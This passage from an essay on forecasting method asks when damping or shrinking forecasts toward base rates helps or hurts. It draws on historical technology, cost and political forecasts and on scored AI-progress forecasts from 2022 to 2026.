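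Even if the damped forecast never reaches the threshold, the actual trend may. Under the model of random breaks, with φ at 0.9, the trend has a 35% chance (0.9 to the power of ten) of surviving all ten steps and reaching the threshold on the undamped date. The damped forecast averages that outcome with the ones in which the trend breaks earlier. Someone who wants to know when AGI might arrive should therefore look at the whole spread of outcomes, not just the damped line.

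The competitions tested damping on straight-line trends in the original units, while AI forecasters usually extend exponential ones. If AI went from half-hour tasks to one-hour tasks in the last step, a straight line adds half an hour per step and reaches six hours after ten more steps. Continued doubling reaches 1,024 hours, and doubling damped at 0.9 reaches 58. So the choice between a straight line and an exponential matters more than whether to damp, and the evidence on damping doesn't show which of the two trends to use.

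The tests also covered short periods, at most 18 months ahead for monthly series and six years ahead for yearly series. They are weak evidence about forecasts of AGI in 2050, though they are closer in length to forecasts for 2028. Most of the series came from business and economics, so long-running technology trends would be a better comparison.

The method doesn't damp every trend, either. If AI progress has been steady or speeding up, the fitting procedure will tend to choose a φ at or near 1, which damps the trend little or not at all. This avoids arbitrarily damping a strong trend, but the procedure uses only past data, so it can't anticipate a shortage of chips, money or electricity. Armstrong and colleagues, who generally favour damping, make an exception for Moore's law. They say that forecasting a slowdown without strong evidence that the causes of the trend had changed would not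 be conservative. They also allow forecasters to move a short-term trend towards a long-term one. For AI, that could mean assuming that a recent burst of progress will slow to the historical rate, a much milder correction than assuming that progress will stop.

These tests don't bear directly on estimates of catastrophic risk. Damping pulls a forecast towards no further change in the same series, by an amount estimated from that series. Shrinking a risk estimate relies on other cases instead, and there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how much to shrink it.

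## Technology and long-range forecasts: where caution helped and where it hurt

The tests of damping used mostly business data and covered forecasts of at most six years. Researchers have also graded forecasts of inventions, costs and political events that ran for ten to thirty years. Caution would have improved many of these forecasts and made others much worse. Hardly any of the studies scored the same forecasts with and without shrinkage, so most of the evidence is indirect. In two cases, though, the published figures are detailed enough to make this comparison.

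### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade the list, and about 45% of the forecasts passed. The best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts to people's homes and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

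Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the 100 to come true. One of his reasons is that they gave odds of up to five to one, or 83%, to innovations on a separate "less likely" list. He admits that a weaker reading is possible, that much of the wording was vague, and that nobody asked other experts in 1967 for their estimates.

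If we follow Muehlhauser's reading, we can treat each forecast as a 92.5% probability and calculate how shrinking would have changed the Brier score (lower is better).

| Forecasts | Share that came true | Raw, 92.5% | Halfway to 45% | 45% for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 45% | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Computers and communication | About 80% | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

Shrinking the forecasts would have helped a lot across the whole list. Nobody in 1967 knew the 45% figure, but a reader who moved each forecast halfway to 50% would have scored 0.32, which is nearly as good. But for computers and communication, moving the forecasts halfway would have made almost no difference, and replacing them with the base rate would have made them much worse.

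Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to sustained trends in the underlying technology. Falling costs let more people experiment, and their work keeps the trend going. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, draws a similar contrast. Someone in 1966 who projected the historical pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and lifestyles would have expected far more change than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics.

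### Whether an invention arrives, and when

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of forecasts from many authors and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasts about computers and robots were also more accurate than others, but the data did not show why.

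*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) included only forecasts of ten years or more, but also covered population, energy, natural resources, the environment and the economy. Mullins's team took 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, and could determine the outcomes of 435. A forecast counted as a success if the gap between the predicted date and the actual date was no more than 30% of the forecast period. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

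| Horizon | Forecasts checked | Successes | Allowed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 3 years either way |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 33% | 3.3 to 6 years |
| More than 20 years | 260 | 36% | More than 6 years |

The success rate is almost flat across horizons, but the longer forecasts were allowed a wider margin of error. A forecaster whose typical error grew in proportion to the horizon would have produced much the same table, so the flat rate doesn't show that forecasters can predict 25 years ahead as accurately as ten.

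Both reviews found that events were as likely to come earlier than predicted as later, but this comparison covers only events that have happened. A predicted invention that hasn't arrived, such as human hibernation, counts as a failure but is left out of the average timing error. Forecasters were therefore unbiased about the timing of the inventions that arrived, but too optimistic about how many would arrive. A reader could correct for this by lowering the probability that an invention ever appears, without pushing back the expected date if it does.

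Fye and colleagues found that events predicted by experts were the most likely to happen eventually, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. In Mullins's sample, forecasts that projected a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, and expert forecasts succeeded 16% of the time. The 16% figure deserves little weight because 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report. Population forecasts succeeded more often (41%) than economic ones (18%).

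Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, ran a similar exercise on the predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil published in 1999. Volunteers rated slightly over 40% of the predictions for 2009 as true or weakly true, but only about a quarter of those for 2019. Kurzweil graded his own record far more generously, which is a good reason to have someone other than the forecaster score predictions.

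### Large construction projects

The best-known use of reference classes is in construction. Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. On average, railways cost 45% more than planned, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more.

His remedy, reference class forecasting, uses the cost overruns of similar past projects to work out how much to add to a new estimate for a given chance of staying within budget. Guidance for the British transport ministry in 2004 recommended adding 40% to the estimated cost of a railway for a 50% chance, and 57% for an 80% chance.

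Flyvbjerg's method raises every estimate in the class by the same percentage, because planners as a group guess too low. Shrinkage instead moves high estimates down and low estimates up. The overruns are strong evidence that planners share a bias, but they don't show that the most extreme estimates are the least accurate.

### Fifty-three falling costs

The cost of making one unit of a product is much more regular than project overruns, which have many causes and vary from project to project. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs fell significantly. For each point in the past, they used six years of data to forecast later costs, up to 20 years ahead. They then compared these 6,391 forecasts with the actual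 costs.

Their forecasting rule is very simple. It takes the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost and assumes that this continues, with no damping. Their main contribution was a way to calculate how wrong the answer is likely to be. If the yearly changes vary around their average with standard deviation *K*, and the forecaster has *m* of them, the variance of the error *τ* years ahead is

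*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate year by year. The second comes from misjudging the trend, an error that grows with every year of extrapolation. For a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes, the bracket is 10 + 20 = 30, so the typical error is 5.5 times *K*. With 33 yearly changes, it falls to 3.6 times *K*. The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice as large because one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this.

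Solar panel prices fell by about 10% a year on average, and *K* was 0.15. Ten years of this trend would bring the price down to 37% of its starting level. With the correction, there is about a two-in-three chance that the actual price will be between 18% and 76% of that starting level. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. Their range is wide because they allow for uncertainty around the trend, but their central forecast still follows the trend exactly.

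For forecasts of up to 11 years, they found no reliable sign that progress was faster or slower than the trend implied. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though the data were thinner. Damping had cut errors by about a tenth on sales and output series, but it had little to correct in these technology costs within the first decade.

Shrinking a technology's trend towards that of other technologies could make a forecast much less accurate. The logarithm of the median technology's price in the sample fell by about 0.07 a year, compared with 0.50 for transistors. A cautious reader who averaged the two rates would have forecast a fall of 0.285 a year for transistors. If transistors had stayed on their old trend for ten years, their actual price would have been less than an eighth of the forecast.

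Farmer and Lafond's sample favors trend extrapolation because they dropped the 13 technologies without a significant fall in cost over their whole record. A forecaster in the middle of that record could not have known which ones to drop. One was nuclear power, whose cost rose. For several decades, expert forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. So the test shows that forecasters can project costs that are already falling, but it provides much less evidence about which new technologies will start to get cheaper.

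Forecasting costs from production instead of the calendar doesn't remove the remaining errors. Wright's law, the main alternative, assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that Wright's law and calendar-based forecasts usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so averaging them would do little to reduce the error.

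### When experts expected too little

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) collected cost forecasts that experts had made in earlier years for six energy technologies, and produced their own forecasts using simple models based on time or production. They checked both sets against actual costs in 2019. The models' central forecasts were closer than the experts', and the actual costs fell within the models' ranges more often. Yet every method underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies.

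The experts expected too little change, so shrinking their forecasts towards "no change" would have added to the error. Their ranges were also generally narrower than the models' in Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, which suggests that they were too confident in their cautious forecasts. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir gave a social reason for this caution. He said experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar prices had already fallen that much in a decade. He also warned that prices may stop falling, and they did rise briefly in 2021 when the silicon used in panels became scarce.

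CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* points out that asking experts is often the only option for a technology too new to have a record. Experts also learn from recent trends, as in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, where specialists expected wind power to become cheaper than earlier forecasts had implied, because costs had fallen so much in the previous five years. But forecasters who revise their estimates only after costs fall will always lag behind a steady trend.

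Official forecasts of global solar installations were too cautious for even longer. The main scenario in the International Energy Agency's yearly outlook repeatedly showed annual installations staying roughly level, but they kept growing. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* describes the same pattern in researchers' large models of energy and the economy, which underestimated how fast renewable power would spread and overestimated its cost.

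Extrapolating the growth trend in full also did badly. Solar energy use grew by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, and Farmer and Lafond calculated that at this rate it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels supplied 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2024, solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, already nearly half the agency's figure for 2050. But generating electricity uses only about 40% of the world's energy, so solar's share of the total was roughly 3%, compared with the 8% implied by the extrapolated trend. A moderately damped forecast would have been more accurate than either the trend or the agency's scenario.

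### Does the pattern hold?

These cases suggest that shrinking hurts forecasts of quantities that follow a steady exponential trend, and helps forecasts of events that need many things to go right. If an innovation depends on five independent steps and each is 85% likely, the chance that all five succeed is 0.85⁵, or 44%, which is about the success rate of Kahn and Wiener's list. Yet a forecaster who finds every step plausible can easily feel 90% sure of the whole. People also have to want the result. As Kay notes, fully automated grocery shops were technically feasible but unpopular.

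Some quantities are hard to forecast. Forecasters who expected nuclear power costs to follow a predictable trend were wrong for decades. Even two quantities from the same industry can behave differently. The price of a solar panel depends mostly on manufacturing, and it kept to its trend. The amount of solar energy in use also depends on power grids, planning rules and competition, and its growth slowed as the total rose. A trend seems more reliable if it has held for a long time and its causes will still apply at the level the forecast reaches. Forecasters can check how long a trend has held from the data, but they need an argument for why its causes will still apply.

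There is also no simple rule in this pattern for forecasts that combine quantities with human decisions. A forecast that solar panels will cost 30 cents a watt by 2030 concerns a quantity, but a forecast that solar power will replace coal by 2040 also depends on decisions by governments and companies. A reader might trust the cost trend and still shrink the forecast about coal toward a reference class.

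### Political forecasts over 25 years

Bold forecasters should struggle with political events, which depend on many people's decisions and follow no smooth trend. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also considered 40 possible border changes and secessions. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear events and 23% of the border events happened.

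The study compared the forecasters with a hypothetical one who gave every case the base rate for its topic and period. The hypothetical forecaster knew the base rates in advance, which the real ones did not, but still scored worse at 10 and 25 years. On nuclear weapons, the 25-year Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.05 for specialists, 0.08 for other well-educated forecasters, and 0.10 for the base rate. On borders, specialists and non-specialists both scored 0.15, against 0.17 for the base rate.

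Replacing a forecast with the base rate is the most extreme form of shrinkage. Tetlock and colleagues didn't test partial shrinkage, but they published the average forecast and its spread for events that happened and for events that didn't. Those figures are enough to estimate how partial shrinkage would have performed and which weight on the raw forecast would have worked best.

| Forecasters | Raw, 25 years | Halfway to base rate | Base rate alone | Best weight at 25 years | Best weight at 10 years |
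|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 0.052 | 0.058 | 0.103 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Non-specialists on nuclear weapons | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.101 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Border specialists | 0.151 | 0.149 | 0.174 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Non-specialists on borders | 0.149 | 0.144 | 0.174 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

At 25 years, shrinking the forecasts halfway to the base rate would have slightly improved three of the four sets and worsened the nuclear specialists'. At ten years, it would have worsened all four, and the nuclear specialists would have done better by moving slightly further from the base rate. At five years, it would clearly have helped only the non-specialists on nuclear weapons. These calculations are biased in favour of shrinking because they use base rates that nobody knew when the forecasts were made.

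The study's test of ways to combine forecasts supports the same conclusion. With enough forecasters, a method that can push the group's forecast further from the base rate did best at 5 and 10 years, but the simple average did slightly better at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters know different useful things about the next decade, but that most of their disagreement about the more distant future is noise. If so, long-range forecasts need more shrinkage than short-range ones.

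Accuracy declines faster on some subjects than on others. As the horizon lengthened, error grew two and a half times as fast on border questions as on nuclear questions. The border forecasters' advantage over the base rate fell from about a third at five years to about an eighth at 25, while the nuclear specialists still had half the base rate's error at 25 years. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2016) measures how well forecasters separated events that happened from those that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The nuclear specialists scored 0.97 even at 25 years, and their lead over non-specialists grew with the horizon. For shorter periods, *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* looks at superforecasters' accuracy about 375 and 125 days before a question closed, and finds the results compatible with a fairly slow decline.

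People also adjusted too little for the length of the period. If the risk stays constant, a 20% chance of an event in five years implies a 36% chance over ten years and 67% over 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more gave lower long-term figures than this calculation implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to the implied figures.

These results deserve limited weight. The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They answered in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round very small risks down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. Most importantly, the specialists' success on nuclear weapons comes largely from having spotted the only three countries that became declared nuclear powers: India, Pakistan and North Korea.

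The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war, which had a base rate of zero since 1945. On average, specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat by 2022 at 11%, and the others put it at 18%. No such attack occurred, so the specialists scored better over the two periods that have ended, with 0.01 against 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a single attack before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, with the specialists scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73.

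## How AI forecasts have scored since 2022

Enough forecasts about AI have now resolved to score a first round. Most looked one to three years ahead and concerned company revenue or benchmarks (standard sets of tasks or exam questions for comparing AI systems). For many, we can check whether shrinking the forecast towards no change, an older trend or a more cautious group's forecast would have brought it closer to the outcome.

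### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Participants worked through the questions in four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

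The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
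| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the other three outcomes 2 to 3.5 times the probability. The same improvement in language models lay behind all four, so it is safer to treat them as closer to one surprise, which would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 3 to 1. Four independent surprises would favour it by about 65 to 1.

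A cautious reader in 2022 might well have moved the experts' forecasts towards those of the superforecasters, who had the better record. For the olympiad, averaging the two groups' log odds would have cut the experts' forecast from 8.6% to 4.5%. Shrinking the forecasts towards "no change" would also have made them less accurate, since the scores rose by more than people expected.

Forecasters would have done better with past benchmark forecasts as their reference class. An analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, studied an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters there had also underestimated progress on benchmarks, but had overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Correcting for this record would mean raising new benchmark forecasts, much as Flyvbjerg's method raises every estimate of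 a railway's cost.

The XPT forecasters made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters' median was 320,000 and the experts' was 600,000. Assuming slower progress would have improved all of these forecasts, and the experts' forecasts needed the larger correction.

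Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. This supports shrinking less strongly than it appears to, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and a "no change" rule does well on both. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which made the group slightly more accurate than the "no change" rule but not the trend rule.

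### What people with short timelines expected of 2025

Most XPT participants did not expect AGI soon. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed a group who did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers of 421 forecasters, recruited largely through social media and a newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

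The next table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes. The "Shrunk halfway" column shows each forecast moved halfway back to the value when it was made.

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Shrunk halfway | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.86 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 71.7% | 88% | 79.9% | 80.9% |
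| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 48.5% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 42.3% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 32% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $10.4 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Shrinking would have improved two of the seven forecasts, SWE-bench and public concern. The SWE-bench result depends on the starting value. Some people answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, when the best score was 55%. Shrinking toward that score would have given a forecast of 71.5%, slightly worse than the raw one. On Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, the forecasters should have moved further from the starting value.

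Revenue was the largest surprise, partly because the starting figure was out of date. Revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year from its true total of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, while many respondents had extrapolated two- to threefold growth. Their ranges were also too narrow. Only 58% of their 80% ranges for revenue contained the answer, compared with 70–87% for the benchmarks.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risks from its models. Their estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the score from answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to say much about skill.

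The forecasts made before and after o3's announcement are the best argument for caution in this survey. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that the median FrontierMath forecast from before the announcement was out of date by the end of 2024, because o3 scored 24%. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher numbers, and their median turned out somewhat too high. Epoch AI's analyst also forecast too high, expecting FrontierMath scores to clearly pass 50% in 2025. Moving the new forecasts part of the way back towards the old ones would have made them more accurate, but ignoring o3's result would have been worse.

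Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with longer timelines did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39). Benchmark scores also may not separate the two views of when AGI will arrive, because passing tests is not the same as doing jobs. Someone can expect AI to pass every test soon and still think AGI is decades away.

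### Forecasting halfway between two trends

Benjamin Todd, who has long argued that AGI could arrive by 2030, reviewed his own and other people's forecasts in October 2026. His review includes an unusually clear example of shrinkage making forecasts less accurate. In early 2025 he saw two trends in AI capabilities, a slower one from before 2024 and a faster one since. He didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the two. It did last, so many of his forecasts were too low.

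Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. If the old trend added one unit a year, the new one would add 1.9, and a forecaster who predicted the midpoint would expect 1.45. After two years, the score would have risen by 3.8 units instead of the expected 2.9, and it would have passed 2.9 about six months earlier than forecast.

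Six months is a modest error, but Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was more than a year behind. He expected AI to reach 32% by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He blames this partly on treating equal percentage-point gains as equal amounts of progress. When a new benchmark is very hard, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. In log odds, those steps are 0.7 and 0.8, whereas going from 10% to 12% is only 0.2. Forecasters who shrink a benchmark forecast should therefore do it in log odds, because a correction in percentage points will be much larger than it looks. Todd also gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would accelerate again.

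Most other forecasters were further behind. Todd forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average for LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public, but AI reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. But Todd may have been too optimistic about the leading companies' revenue, which he put at $225 billion. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now.

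LEAP also asked forecasters to predict AI's time horizon at the end of 2026, meaning the length of software task that AI completes with 80% reliability. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours, the experts 3.4 and the public 3, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Shrinking the experts' forecast halfway towards the 1.5-hour horizon at the start of the survey, on a logarithmic scale, would have given 2.3 hours, which was already below METR's measurement. Todd had predicted about 6 hours and considered that on track in October.

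The leaders of AI companies are the main group whose forecasts did need shrinking. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took between six and 18 months. Suppose a reader had shrunk a six-month forecast towards the forty-year base rate used in earlier examples, averaging logarithms. A weight of 1 on the raw forecast would have left it at six months, a weight of 0.75 would have given 18 months, and a weight of 0.5 would have given four and a half years.

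Todd's review is limited as evidence because he was partly scoring himself and chose which forecasts to discuss. The forecasts also all cover the same period of fast progress. When one cause speeds up many quantities at once, everyone who expected slower progress is wrong about all of them, so those errors count as only one piece of evidence against cautious forecasts.

### Thirty years out on mathematics

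AI researchers made the largest forecasting error. Todd describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

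A base rate would not have corrected the survey respondents' forecast of 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute named its seven Millennium problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by the time of the survey. That rate suggests about one further solution every 25 years from anyone, which makes 2054 look reasonable. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one of the problems by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

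In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, correctly predicted that AI would make this kind of progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". A rule of discarding extravagant claims would have rejected this correct forecast, though one success doesn't show that Schmidt's other forecasts deserve full weight.

### Grading the most aggressive scenario

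*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened. They estimated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario and concluded that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, new data had raised this estimate to about 75%, and in August the group put it at 70–90%.

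The 65% combines very different results:

- **Fixing software:** the scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- **Company value:** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, a level that the scenario had leading companies reaching in June.
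- **Time horizon:** growth was at 104% of the pace in the model that the group had meant to use, but 66% of the pace on its published graph, which contained an error.

The summary figure also depends on how the group averages. Averaging by category gives 58–66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures, although the higher ones made their scenario look better.

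These grades give a rough estimate of how much shrinkage the scenario needed. At 65% of the predicted pace, progress predicted to take two years takes 3.1 years. Shrinking the two-year forecast toward a forty-year base rate on a logarithmic scale gives the same result if the raw forecast has a weight of 0.86. The weight is 0.90 at 75% of the pace and 0.96 at 90%. So even the boldest well-known forecast needed only a mild correction on the quantities measured so far. Giving the forecast and the base rate equal weight would have turned two years into nearly nine. The calculation assumes that the later events, which matter most, will run late by the same proportion as the early ones.

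Also, the scenario showed the single course of events that the group thought most likely, not a median forecast. Such a course can easily come earlier than the median, the date with even odds.

### Later, then earlier

The group's dates moved later during 2025, and then earlier again. The best record of these changes is for forecasts of an "automated coder", which exists when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) is the source for the first two rows, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) is the source for the last.

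| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change had several causes. METR had revised its time-horizon tests, and new models had stayed on the faster trend. One of those models, Claude Opus 4.6, also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. That reduction rests on his judgment of a single model. People who had just seen o3 made a similar judgment about FrontierMath, and their forecasts were somewhat too high.

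The medians alone make the group look much more certain than it is. In August, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving before June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. His forecast already gives some weight to decades of delay, so shrinking his median would misrepresent it.

The November update moved the group's dates again, relying most on an 11-week METR study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's investigators examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, and tentatively attributed about 80% of that acceleration to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, so Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under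 their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4%.

Shrinkage suits this case because the forecasters supplied their own prior. When a result looks this unlikely, either the model was wrong or the measurement is too high. In one method, the group treated METR's estimate as correct and kept only the simulated futures that matched it. Half of these had a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. For a compromise, suppose the model's middle estimate was a speed-up of 1.2 times. Suppose also that METR's range for the overall acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times, would contain the truth 90% of the time, and that the part due to AI is equally uncertain. The normal–normal rule then gives METR's figure a weight of about 0.4 and produces a combined estimate of 1.4 times.

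That compromise is right only if the model's high confidence was justified. A few forecasters built the model in under a year, with little data on how AI speeds up research, so a surprise this large should also lower a reader's trust in it. Ord raised the same objection to the normal curve in another setting, and it means METR's figure should get more weight than 0.4. I would not trust the exact answer from either method, and the group itself combined several methods before settling on 2027.

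The measurement has weaknesses too. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the investigators analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much better the full evidence is than the published graph.

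### A lasting speed-up or a single jump

Whether to shrink the newest forecasts depends a good deal on whether the recent pace will last. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of AI ability. It fitted each curve to early data, used it to predict later data, then added one more observation and repeated. The main test was how well the curves predicted the following six months.

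On three of the four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), two straight lines fit the data best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. On WeirdML, models get only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training. Epoch AI warns that the three accelerating measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and training works best.

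Several faster-growing curves did nearly as well, so the test doesn't establish whether the pace changed once or growth keeps accelerating. It does show that ignoring the 2024 acceleration would have made forecasts worse. But it included no curve that gradually flattens, so it doesn't show whether a damped version of the new trend would have been more accurate than the undamped one.

Newer evidence comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed figures OpenAI had published for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and has fallen seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year, since February 2026.

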